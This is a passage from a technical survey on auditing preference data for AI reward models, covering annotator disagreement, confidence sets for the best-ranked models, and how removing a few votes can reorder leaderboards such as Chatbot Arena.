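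Keeping only strong preferences may not help much, because they may not be much more widely shared than weak ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by setting aside one annotator's judgement, keeping pairs on which all the others chose the same winner, and checking whether the missing annotator agreed. That annotator agreed only 3.65 percentage points more often when the others had expressed stronger preferences (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). Requiring the others to be unanimous had already removed many doubtful pairs, which may have made the effect of strength look smaller. Still, the strength annotators report seems to add little information once we know that several of them agree.

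Some existing datasets contain accidental retests. PRISM had no planned repetition, but Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for cases where a participant had scored the same or a nearly identical exchange more than once. They found 683 cases, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and AI model were exactly the same. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

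This is good evidence that scores can be unstable, but choices may be more stable than it suggests. PRISM participants often scored several responses side by side, so the same greeting might score 100 next to poor alternatives and 50 next to better ones. A person could change the scores of two responses and still prefer the same one.

### Comparing people with random answers

An auditor can also test whether the data differ from random answers. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) developed tests for this in *TASTE* and applied them to AI-generated graphic design. They recruited two groups of five professional designers. For each prompt, a designer compared images from four AI models, two at a time, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking. They did this for nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion.

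They then calculated three statistics and compared them with what five random rankings would produce:

- Kendall's tau measures how similarly two people rank the images. It is the share of image pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so random rankings average 0.
- The majority share is the proportion of the five designers who chose the more popular image in a pair. It averages 68.8% for random rankings, because the larger side always has at least three of the five votes. Zhu and colleagues list 62.5%, but that is the chance of a three-to-two split.
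- A cycle occurs when a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Random rankings produce one on 21.1% of prompts.

For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from well-known datasets on sushi, films and photo-style AI images.

| Data | Mean Kendall's tau | Mean majority share | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0 | 68.8% | 21.1% |
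| Designers: colour harmony | 0.103 | 72.3% | 13.8% |
| Designers: correct rendering of requested text | 0.224 | 76.7% | 6.2% |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 73.9% | 10.7% |
| Films | 0.216 | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| Photo-style images from the four best generators | 0.302 | 79.0% | 6.0% |

The designers' answers were clearly not random on any of the nine criteria, but they agreed only weakly. Averaged over the criteria, tau was about 0.15, which means two designers put a pair of images in the same order only 58% of the time. They agreed least about colour and most about whether the image contained the right text, which is close to a factual question.

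Zhu and colleagues also argue that cycles would be more common than in random data if the designers belonged to factions with incompatible tastes, and rarer if they shared a weak preference with some noise. Cycle rates ranged from 6.2% to 15.0% and were significantly below random on four of the nine criteria. They conclude that there are no factions and that a single reward model is appropriate.

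The argument doesn't work when there are only two factions, each with a fixed ranking of the images. Suppose three designers always prefer minimal designs and two always prefer ornate ones. The larger faction wins every vote, so the majority preferences follow its ranking and never form a cycle. Cycles require at least three different rankings. A low cycle rate is therefore evidence against several evenly matched factions, but compatible with a consistent minority that is always outvoted.

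Each designer's choices were internally consistent, with no cycles, whereas random choices in all six comparisons would produce at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. However, the designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled, which may have removed inconsistencies. They ranked the images only once, so the data don't show whether they would have given the same ranking a week later.

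*TASTE* also shows how hard it is to estimate the agreement ceiling. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. If each designer sided with the majority view with the same probability on every pair, that probability would be 69.5%, and the expected shares would be 16.5%, 38.6% and 44.9%, which fit the data reasonably well. But the observed shares also fit a mixture in which designers guess on 53% of pairs and pick the majority's choice 79% of the time on the rest. The best possible model would then predict only 63% of fresh labels, rather than 69.5%. Even with five designers per pair, the data barely distinguish these explanations.

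Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling higher, at 74.1%. They describe it as how often a designer correctly predicts the majority choice of the other four, but their formula counts the designer's own vote in the majority, so random rankings would score 68.8%. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting ties as half right, lowers the figure to 60%, against 50% for random rankings. Their reward model matched the majority of all five designers on 61.1% of pairs. They describe this as 13 points below the ceiling, but it is probably much closer to what a designer could achieve.

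### What disagreement means

Two groups of researchers have studied disagreement in preference data and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of it reflects people's individual tastes. They sorted the causes of disagreement they found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories. The table shows the most common categories other than refusals. The percentages add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a single pair can have several causes.

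| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that some annotators may have missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

The other categories concern refusals, which mattered mainly in MultiPref. Annotators disagreed about whether the assistant should refuse a request and how it should word a refusal.

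The researchers who inferred these causes agreed only moderately about which ones applied (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). Their selection of pairs also favours their conclusion, because they left out pairs on which annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences, where people are most likely to guess. The taxonomy therefore describes the more serious disagreements and is weak evidence about noise in the dataset as a whole.

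Ghafouri and colleagues argue instead that many responses may not be preferences, so fitting a model to each person's answers would be premature. They classified the 44 inconsistent ratings from PRISM as 25 non-attitudes, 14 preferences constructed on the spot, four apparent mistakes about the task, and one genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and other generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, while those on value-laden questions were mostly constructed preferences.

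The 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so their breakdown can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also classified a rating as a non-attitude partly because they couldn't think of a plausible reason to have a preference, so it is unsurprising that greetings were put in that category.

PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, provides stronger evidence that wording affects judgements. In it, 16.7% of ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. More consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers infer that inconsistency makes the data too permissive. But an annotator who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has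 little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could partly explain the correlation.

Statistical models can estimate how reliable each annotator is, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such models aren't enough because different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. They would give little or no weight to answers that reflect no preference, and improve the question when the answer depends on its wording. This seems right, although they acknowledge that no one has yet shown that sorting responses this way produces better reward models.

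Neither side has the data to settle the dispute. The best test would be to ask annotators who disagreed on a pair to judge it again. If they differ in taste, they should repeat their own choices far more often than they match each other's. The test need not be expensive, since about 330 repeated judgements, spread over many annotators, would be enough to estimate the repeat rate to within 5 percentage points.

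Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller score gaps to pairs of responses that divide annotators than to pairs on which they agree. The gap for a divided pair should be small whether the disagreement reflects taste or noise, because the annotators have given no strong reason to favour either response. The test used AUROC, which here is the chance that a divided pair gets a smaller gap than an agreed one. Standard reward models scored between 0.400 and 0.494, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help. Training an assistant on these scores would push it towards one side of a divided pair as strongly as towards a response that everyone prefers.

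Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did better, reaching 0.615 on MultiPref and up to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best version on MultiPref also predicted individual choices as accurately as the standard models did. The improvement shows that the text contains some information about which pairs will divide people, but even these models often fail to identify those pairs.

### Using reward models to find wrong labels

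Because repeated human labels are expensive, some researchers use reward models to look for mistakes. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked HH-RLHF with eight reward models that had scored well on a standard benchmark. For 7.1% of the labels, none of the models agreed with the crowdworker's choice, and for another 18.7%, only one to three did. The paper concludes that over a quarter of the dataset may be unreliable.

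They also had three people re-examine 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of committee support. The new annotators could say that both responses were good or both were bad. They agreed with the original label more often when more of the committee supported it. Where no model supported the label and the new annotators also rejected it, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes. In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, but the crowdworker chose a response that suggested board games again.

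So the committee can find real errors, but how often it disagrees with the labels isn't a good measure of how many are wrong. Suppose the committee predicted the majority view correctly on every pair and each crowdworker had an 80% chance of choosing it. The committee would contradict about 20% of the labels, including many from careful people who held a minority view. Reversing those labels would erase the evidence that people disagreed.

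The committee's majority view may also differ from that of people. Reward models are trained on preference data, often from overlapping sources, so eight models can share the same bias, such as one towards longer answers. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than the agreement of eight independent judges. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models can favour one answer just as strongly on pairs that divide people as on pairs that don't. Even human groups can each be unanimous and still contradict each other, as Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed.

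Some pairs have no correct label for a committee to recover. All eight models agreed with the label on only 22% of the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, compared with 42% of the helpfulness pairs. The new annotators often said that both responses in a harmlessness pair were bad, for instance because both gave advice on cheating in exams. The original crowdworkers and the reward models had to choose one anyway, so a disagreement between them in such cases is not evidence that either made a mistake.

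Yeh and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for the committee, deciding which pairs need more human attention. Annotators could recheck labels that every model rejects, and developers could collect extra labels for pairs on which the models disagree. An auditor who does this should also have annotators recheck a random sample of the labels that the committee accepted. Otherwise the auditor can't estimate how many errors the reward models share with the original annotators.

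## Finding which items could be the best

Agreement and retest rates measure how reliable a single choice is, but developers usually want to draw a conclusion from many choices, such as which of several AI models people like best. With limited data, the item with the highest estimated score may be ahead of a slightly better one by luck. A confidence-based top-choice set therefore lists every item that the data cannot rule out as best. Several items can also share the top because people's preferences conflict, but that case needs a different kind of set, which more votes would not shrink.

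### A worked example

Suppose annotators compare four items and cast 100 votes on each pair.

| Pair | Votes | z-value |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 2.0 |
| A against C, and A against D | 80–20 each | 6.0 |
| B against C, and B against D | 73–27 each | 4.6 |
| C against D | 50–50 | 0 |

We start by estimating the score gaps. The simplest estimate for A and B is the log of the odds, log(60/40) = 0.405. If the two items were equally good, a gap estimated from 100 votes would have a standard error of about 0.2, so the z-value, which is the gap divided by this standard error, is 2.0.

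The test for a difference between A and B should use the standard error of the gap between their scores, not whether their separate intervals overlap. If the two scores have independent errors of equal size, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 2.8 times its standard error. A direct two-sided test requires only 1.96 times, so the overlap check misses many real differences.

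Next we correct for making several comparisons. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a z-value of 1.645, and A's lead over B would pass if they were the only two items. But with four items, the set wrongly excludes the best one whenever it appears to lose clearly to any of its three rivals. If all four items were equally good, three tests at 1.645 would wrongly exclude a given item 14% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by three, which raises the threshold to 2.13, and A's lead over B falls below that.

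Finally, we convert the results into ranks. An item's best possible rank is one plus the number of items that clearly beat it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number it clearly beats. Nothing clearly beats A or B, and each clearly beats both C and D, so A and B rank 1 or 2, while C and D rank 3 or 4. The top-choice set contains every item that could rank first, which here is {A, B}. Guaranteeing that all four ranges are correct at once requires a stricter threshold of 2.64, but the ranges stay the same.

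The 95% means that if we repeated the whole survey many times, the set would contain the best item at least 95% of the time. Having both A and B in the set does not mean they are equally good. The result here is close to the boundary, because the same 60% share from 114 votes would have excluded B. An auditor should still fix the number of votes in advance, because adding votes until B drops out would exclude the best item more than 5% of the time.

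The z-value of 2.0 uses only the direct votes between A and B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all 600 votes also uses the results against C and D. The estimated gap between A and B hardly changes, but its standard error falls to 0.155 and the z-value rises to 2.6, which would leave A alone in the set. If B had beaten C and D 80 times each, as A did, the same direct votes would give a gap of about 0.24 and a z-value of 1.6 under the model. The model's extra evidence depends on the assumption that one score per item explains every pair. Where that assumption is doubtful, it is safer to rely on direct votes and collect more of them.

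### Rank intervals and screening sets

The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold higher than necessary, especially with dozens of items, because it ignores how the gaps are related. If A's score is too high by chance, all of A's gaps are too large. When four scores are equally precise, allowing for this lowers the threshold from 2.13 to 2.06, and the reduction is larger with more items. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that estimates the right threshold from the data.

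Their method also covers data in which people pick one favourite from several items. If *S* is the set of items on offer, the chance that a person picks item *i* is

$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}$$

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers assume that each possible set of *M* items has the same chance of being included in the study, and that people judge each included set *L* times. The researchers fit the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

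They then find the threshold by a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data. For each of the *L* rounds, they calculate how far the choices departed from the fitted model's predictions. They multiply all of a round's departures by the same random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, add up the results across rounds, and record the largest standardised gap between any two items under study. They repeat this several hundred times with new random numbers and set the threshold, *c*, at the value that the largest gap exceeds only 5% of the time. Using one random number for a whole round preserves the correlations between errors in that round.

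If *s_km* is the standard error of the gap between items *k* and *m*, the interval for the rank of item *m* among *n* items runs from

$$1+\#\{k:\hat r_k-\hat r_m>c\,s_{km}\}\quad\text{to}\quad n-\#\{k:\hat r_m-\hat r_k>c\,s_{km}\}$$

where # counts the items that meet the condition. This is the same counting rule as in the four-item example.

Often an auditor wants to know only whether an item could be among the best *K*. Then only the lower end of the interval matters, so a one-sided threshold is enough. If at least *K* other items clearly beat an item, we can reject the claim that it belongs in the top *K*. A top-*K* screening set applies this rule to every item, using a single threshold that covers them all, and keeps the items we can't reject. With 95% confidence, the set contains all of the true top *K*. When *K* is 1, it is a top-choice set.

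Fan and colleagues prove that these guarantees hold in the limit as the number of items grows, if the scores lie within a fixed range, the choices are independent, and the number of rounds grows faster than a power of log *n*. The last condition rules out data in which each set was judged only once. With a single round, fitting makes each item's departures sum to exactly zero, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty would be zero and every gap would appear real.

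Their simulations show that a fine ranking needs a lot of data. They gave 60 items evenly spaced scores, so that each item would beat the one ranked just below it 50.8% of the time, and had simulated people choose from sets of three. Even with about 6,800 choices involving each item, the interval for the tenth-best item's rank covered between six and seven positions on average, compared with about eleven for an earlier method that used a Bonferroni-style bound. A screening set for the five best items contained 8.8 items on average.

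With three times as many choices, the rank interval covered about four positions and the screening set contained seven items. The intervals contained the true rank in all 500 repetitions, so they are somewhat wider than needed for a 95% guarantee.

The researchers also tested whether particular items belonged in the top ten. With 6,800 choices per item, they ruled out the eleventh-best item only 0.8% of the time but the fifteenth-best 98.6% of the time. The fifteenth would lose to the tenth by only about 54 to 46, and detecting that difference reliably took thousands of choices per item.

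For a test on real opinions, they used ratings of 100 jokes from 14,116 people who had rated all of them. They drew roughly 8,000 sets of three jokes and, for each set, took the favourites of 80 randomly chosen people, which gave about 650,000 choices. The two leading jokes both had a rank range of 1 to 2, so the top-choice set contained both. The joke in third place had a range of 3 to 8, and a screening set for the top five contained nine jokes. These intervals describe the opinions of those 14,116 people. The uncertainty about people in general is larger, because each person supplied an average of 46 choices.

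The formula for favourites suits datasets such as Community Alignment because it treats a pick among four responses as one observation instead of three wins. But it assumes that a new option takes votes from the existing ones in proportion to their popularity, which can fail when responses are similar. Suppose 60% of people prefer long answers to short ones, and we offer them one short answer and two nearly identical long ones. The long answers may get 30% each and the short one 40%. The model then gives the short answer the highest score, although it would lose to either long answer by 60 to 40. Before building a top-choice set from such data, an auditor should check whether the options often include near-duplicates.

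### When each set is judged only once

Many preference datasets contain comparisons made only once. In *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024) removed the need for repeated comparisons and allowed the sets of compared items to differ in size.

The spectral method scores items using a random walk between them. From each item, the walker can step only to items that people chose over it, and steps more often to those that won more often. Over a long walk, the share of time spent at an item measures its strength, and the logarithm of that share is its score. In a small example from the paper, customers make seven choices among sets of two to four products, and the walker spends 44%, 30%, 11%, 11% and 4% of the time at the five products. The walker can't leave an item that has never lost, so every item must be reachable from every other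 through a chain of wins.

A win in a large set produces more possible steps than a win in a pair, so the method gives each choice a weight. The researchers first weight choices by the size of the set and estimate the scores, then use those scores to calculate better weights and estimate again. With suitable weights, the estimates are as precise in large samples as those from the method in their 2022 paper. The bootstrap now draws a separate random number for each choice instead of each round, so it works when *L* is 1. The rules for rank intervals and screening sets stay the same, and the paper adds a test of whether an item's rank differs between two groups.

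Single judgements are enough only if the comparisons link the items well. When the list of comparisons is fixed, the theory requires each of the *n* items to appear roughly equally often. The number of comparisons per item must also be much larger than √*n* times the most comparisons made of any one pair. With 10,000 items and no repeated pairs, each item would need far more than 100 comparisons. If the sets of items to compare are sampled uniformly at random, each item needs far fewer comparisons, a number that grows as a power of log *n*.

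Fan and colleagues tested the method on people's choices among 196 films and on citations between 33 statistics journals, counting each citation as a vote for the cited journal. For 2011–2015, the top-choice set of journals had two members, although each had more than 5,000 comparisons. The interval for the rank of a journal with only 224 comparisons ran from 18th to 30th. Items with less data get wider intervals, which matters for preference datasets in which some AI models appear far more often than others.

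### Combining human and AI judgements

Human votes are expensive, so developers often ask an AI judge to compare responses instead. AI judgements are plentiful, so the resulting confidence intervals can be very narrow, but they describe the AI's preferences rather than people's. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller number of human votes to correct for the difference between the two.

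One method ranks models by win rate, the chance that people prefer a model's response to one from another model picked at random. Suppose an AI judge gives model A a win rate of 62% in 5,000 comparisons. People have also judged 1,000 other comparisons, and on those the AI gives A 61% while people give it 55%. The AI overestimates A's win rate by 6 points there, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%. If the AI's judgements correlate with people's, this estimate is more precise than one from the 1,000 human votes alone. The method also gives the AI's judgements less weight when they carry little information about human choices.

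The method next builds a single confidence region for all the win rates. If A is ahead of B throughout the region, the method treats A as clearly better. It then counts clear wins and losses as before to find each item's range of possible positions, called a rank-set. Chatzi and colleagues prove that, as the number of human votes grows, the chance that all the rank-sets are correct is at least the chosen level, such as 95%. The proof assumes that the prompts and votes are independent draws from fixed distributions and that people vote honestly. It holds even if the AI disagrees with people.

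The sets are wider than necessary for this guarantee. With 12 models at the 95% level, the region separates two models only if their gap exceeds 4.6 standard errors, while a Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs would require a gap of 3.4. An auditor who cares only about the top of the ranking could keep the corrected win rates and use a lower threshold.

To test the method, the researchers used 14,947 comparisons of 12 models from Chatbot Arena, each with one human vote and judgements from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They repeatedly sampled 6,336 comparisons, 96 for each pair of models, and used the ranking from all the human votes in the sample as a baseline. The combined method used the AI judge's verdicts on the whole sample but only 990 of the human votes, or 15 per pair.

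The most likely rank differed from the baseline for seven of the 12 models, including the top two, with GPT-4's judgements alone, and for three once the 990 human votes were added. The sets from GPT-4 alone were narrower but agreed with the human sets much less often, so their precision was misleading. Adding judgements from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the human votes balanced narrow sets and agreement with the baseline better than the human votes alone did. Adding more human votes improved the results quickly at first and then more slowly.

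The baseline is an estimate of the true ranking. It includes the 990 votes that the combined method used, so the combined method looks somewhat more accurate than it is. The AI judges date from early 2024, so the size of their errors is weak evidence of how large newer judges' errors are. But the correction is useful for any judge whose bias is unknown, because it measures that bias directly.

### When the best item depends on the prompt

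All the methods so far give each AI model a single score, but a model may be best at programming and mediocre at poetry. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models Evaluation*, let the scores vary with the prompt.

They describe each prompt by a list of numerical features, so that similar prompts lie close together. They estimate a model's score on a prompt from comparisons on nearby prompts, giving the closest ones the most weight. They then test whether one model beats another on every prompt in a chosen domain. A bootstrap like the one above sets the threshold, but it has to allow for the largest error across all prompts as well as all models.

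The results form a confidence diagram. Each model is a point, and an arrow between two models means that one clearly beats the other throughout the domain. If A beats B and B beats C, the diagram omits the arrow between A and C because the other two imply it. To find as many differences as possible, the procedure first uses a threshold that covers all pairs, then sets aside the pairs it has separated and calculates a lower threshold for the rest. It repeats this until no new arrows appear. The diagram represents every ranking consistent with its arrows, and Wang and colleagues prove that the true ranking is among them with at least 95% confidence in large samples. The top-choice set consists of the models that no arrow places below another.

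A diagram can rule out more orders than a list of rank ranges can. Suppose the data show only that A beats C and that B beats D. A and B can each rank from first to third, and C and D from second to fourth. Eight orders fit these ranges, but two of them contradict the data. ADBC puts D above B, and BCAD puts C above A. The diagram excludes both, which leaves six.

These conclusions need a lot of data. The theory assumes that the scores change smoothly, that every kind of prompt in the domain is reasonably common, and that the number of votes near any given prompt grows with the number of models. Nearby votes become scarce as the number of features increases. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and we use only prompts within 0.1 of a given prompt on every feature, we keep about 20% of the votes with one feature and 0.8% with three. With three features, 10,000 votes on two models would leave about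 80 that we could use for that prompt.

Wang and colleagues applied the diagrams to language models in several medical domains, where choosing the wrong model can have serious consequences. An auditor needs to know why two models both remain in this top-choice set. There may be too few votes to separate them, or each may be better on some of the prompts. More votes solve only the first problem. If model A's estimated score is clearly higher on one kind of prompt and model B's on another, it makes more sense to report a separate set for each kind.

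### Applying the sets to reward-model data

The real data in these four papers cover jokes, journal citations, films, Chatbot Arena votes and evaluations of medical language models. None of the papers builds its sets from reward-model training data, which have a different structure, so an auditor first has to decide what the items are.

If the items are individual responses, the sets tell us almost nothing. No comparisons link responses to different prompts, so the auditor has to build a separate set for each prompt, and most prompts have very few votes. Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to response B. The standard error of the vote share with *n* votes is about 0.5/√*n*. For a 5-point lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, we need

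$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 384$$

It takes about 380 votes to distinguish an observed 55–45 split from an even one. If the true preference is 55–45, a test with that many votes succeeds only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below 55% as above it. An 80% chance of success requires about 780 votes.

The datasets described earlier usually have between one and four votes per pair, with one in HH-RLHF and four in MultiPref. If two responses are equally good, the chance that all four voters choose a particular one is 1/16, or 6.25%. This is above the 5% threshold, so even four unanimous votes can't exclude the other response, and every top-choice set in MultiPref would contain both. HelpSteer2-Preference has five labels for some pairs, and five unanimous votes would be just enough to exclude a response, since the chance is 3.1%.

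An auditor who wanted all 10,461 sets in MultiPref to be correct at once would have to divide the 5% by 10,461, and each pair would then need 18 unanimous votes. Collecting 384 votes on every pair would take about four million votes, and the dataset has roughly 42,000. Developers are unlikely to pay for this, and a reward model doesn't need it because it learns from many weakly labelled pairs together. But the calculation shows that a recorded winner in such a dataset is usually weak evidence of which of the two responses people prefer.

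Pooling votes across prompts makes up for the shortage of votes and makes the sets useful again, as long as the question is about models or a shared feature such as length. If the items are the AI models that wrote the responses, one vote on each of 384 prompts gives about as much information about their overall win rates as 384 votes on one prompt. Some differences will still be too small to settle. The two closest models in Jha's analysis of MultiPref were 0.8 percentage points apart. If the six models appeared equally often, that gap is at most about 1.3 standard errors, even if all four labels on every pair were independent. Neither model would clearly beat the other, so their rank ranges would overlap.

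Pooled votes cannot show which response is better on a particular prompt, and the overall result depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose model A wins 80% of the votes on programming prompts and 30% on writing prompts. If the two categories are equally common, A wins 55% overall and comes first. If 70% of the prompts are about writing, A wins 45% and comes second. Either result could be statistically clear and still mislead a developer whose users ask a different mix of questions. Reporting a top-choice set for each category avoids this, but each set is then based on fewer votes.

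Pooling votes also does not correct a habit that the annotators share, such as favouring longer answers when in a hurry. More votes from them will produce a smaller top-choice set that includes the more long-winded model. AI judgements could narrow the set further, but Chatzi and colleagues' method treats human choices as the target, so its correction would shift the AI judgements towards the hurried votes.

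The number of annotators matters as well as the number of votes. Suppose 20 people each cast 20 votes, and their individual rates of choosing A vary around the average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their 400 votes give only about as much precision as 100 votes from 100 different people, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 20 people took part. A bootstrap that treats the votes as independent would produce standard errors about half the correct size. The auditor can avoid this by resampling whole annotators, if the dataset identifies them and includes enough of them. In Anthropic's early data, most of which came from a few prolific workers, even a correct calculation would give wide intervals for the preferences of crowdworkers in general.

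## Testing whether a few comparisons decide the ranking

A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if we collected the votes again. An auditor can also look for the smallest number of existing votes whose removal would put a different model first or change which models are in the top *k*. If removing two votes out of more than fifty thousand is enough, a developer should be wary of picking a model because it came first.

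### How removal differs from resampling

A bootstrap redraws votes at random, so the votes it leaves out favour both sides and their effects mostly cancel. A removal test checks the worst case, in which every vote taken out favours the same side.

Suppose A beats B by 5,200 votes to 4,800. Removing 401 of A's wins, or 4% of the votes, puts B ahead. Now suppose A wins by 502,000 to 498,000. Removing 4,001 of A's wins, or only 0.4% of the votes, puts B ahead. Yet A's lead has a z-value of 4 in both cases, so the evidence that voters prefer A is equally strong.

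Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed the general method for economics. They showed that this kind of sensitivity can arise in a large dataset even when the statistical model is exactly right. They argue that the sensitivity still matters, because missing data are rarely missing at random and because the people a conclusion is applied to always differ a little from the people in the sample. In the second example, a shift in who votes that is too small to notice could reverse the result. They advise researchers to keep such results but treat them as less likely to hold in slightly different populations.

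In slides about leaderboards, Huang and colleagues take from this work the rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. This test gets harder to pass as data accumulate. In a contest between two items, the share of votes that must be removed to erase a lead is the lead's z-value divided by the square root of the number of votes. A lead that is just statistically significant therefore passes with fewer than about 38,000 votes and fails with more.

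### How the check finds the votes

There are too many possible sets of votes to try them all. *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, from MIT News, reports more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes from a dataset of 57,000. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts Broderick's method to the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

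The test first fits the ranking model to all the votes and records the top *k* models. That set can change only if a model inside it swaps places with one outside, so only those pairs need checking. With 64 models, there are 63 such pairs for first place and 295 for the top five. The test starts with the pair that has the smallest score gap, because it is the most likely to swap.

For that pair, they estimate how much the gap would change if they removed each vote in the dataset:

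$$\text{change in gap}\approx-\ell_n\,(y_n-p_n)$$

Here *y_n* is 1 if the first model in vote *n* won and 0 if it lost, and *p_n* is its chance of winning according to the fitted scores. The factor *ℓ_n* measures how strongly a comparison between those two models affects the gap, and it shrinks as the models appear in more votes. Suppose the fitted scores give a leading model a 95% chance against a weak one. Removing one of the leading model's losses to the weak one changes the gap by 0.95*ℓ_n*, 19 times the 0.05*ℓ_n* change from removing a win, so the procedure tends to pick out upsets.

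Next, they remove the votes that contribute most to the higher-scoring model's lead over the other model in the pair, up to a chosen share of the data. These votes can involve any models, not only the two in the pair. Finally, they refit the Bradley-Terry model without those votes and check whether the pair has swapped order. If it hasn't, they move on to the next pair.

If the check reports a change in the ranking, the change is certain, because refitting the model without the removed votes confirms it. Removing fewer votes might also have changed the ranking. Failing to find a change is much weaker evidence, because the check estimates the effect of removing a group of votes by adding up their individual effects. Votes that each have little effect when removed alone can still change the ranking when removed together. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025)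 describes a method for linear regression that calculates both a lower and an upper bound on the effect of removals, so it can sometimes prove that a result is safe. The leaderboard check has no such upper bound.

### What it takes to change first place

Huang and colleagues tested several leaderboards and, for comparison, two sets of sports results. The leaderboards included Vision Arena, which collects votes on answers about images, Search Arena, which collects them on answers from models that search the web, and WebDev Arena, which collects them on web applications. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), at the University of Waterloo, later ran a similar check in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*.

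| Data | Judged by | Votes or games | Removals that change first place (Huang and colleagues) | Share of data | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | The public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 |
| Vision Arena | The public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 50 |
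| WebDev Arena | The public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 |
| Search Arena | The public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – |
| MT-Bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | – |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 6 |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The Chatbot Arena votes date from the GPT-4 period, and the two models that swapped places were both previews of GPT-4. The Waterloo group used the same votes, so their check supports the finding but doesn't extend it to newer models. Their counts are sometimes much higher, especially for WebDev Arena. Some of the difference may come from how each group treated ties, but it is also a reason not to treat these counts as exact minimums.

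These percentages depend partly on how many votes don't involve the leading models. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped. Ten thousand extra votes between mediocre models would lower the percentage without making the leader's position any less secure. A fairer denominator is the number of votes on a typical model, which is about 1,800 in Chatbot Arena and 1,100 in MT-Bench. The removals are then about 0.1% for Chatbot Arena and 8% for MT-Bench, so MT-Bench is still far more stable.

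Percentages also make rankings from small datasets look more robust than they are. By percentage, the tennis ranking is over a hundred times more robust than the basketball one. But the tennis dataset has just 278 matches, so 1% of it is fewer than three matches, and the ranking depends on only six.

Rankings from human and AI judges were similarly sensitive to a few comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, first place was more sensitive with human votes, but the top three were slightly more sensitive with AI votes. In MT-Bench, the AI-judged rankings were more sensitive throughout. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of judge is systematically worse.

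Lower positions in Chatbot Arena can change just as easily. Removing three votes, all wins by Qwen1.5-72B-chat over one of the GPT-4 previews, changed the top five. The top ten and the top twenty each changed after one vote was removed, while changing the top three required removing 29.

The overall order held up much better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 Chatbot Arena votes to disturb the whole ranking as much as possible. After they removed those votes, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was about 0.994, so only about six of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. Reversing 30 votes instead lowered tau to about 0.985, which means about 15 pairs had changed order. They count this as a failure of robustness too, but it would hardly matter to a developer who wanted to know roughly how good a model was.

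### Near-ties and noisy votes

The Chatbot Arena result does not by itself show that the votes are bad, because a near-tie between models would have the same effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that apparent differences between models may be artefacts of noise.

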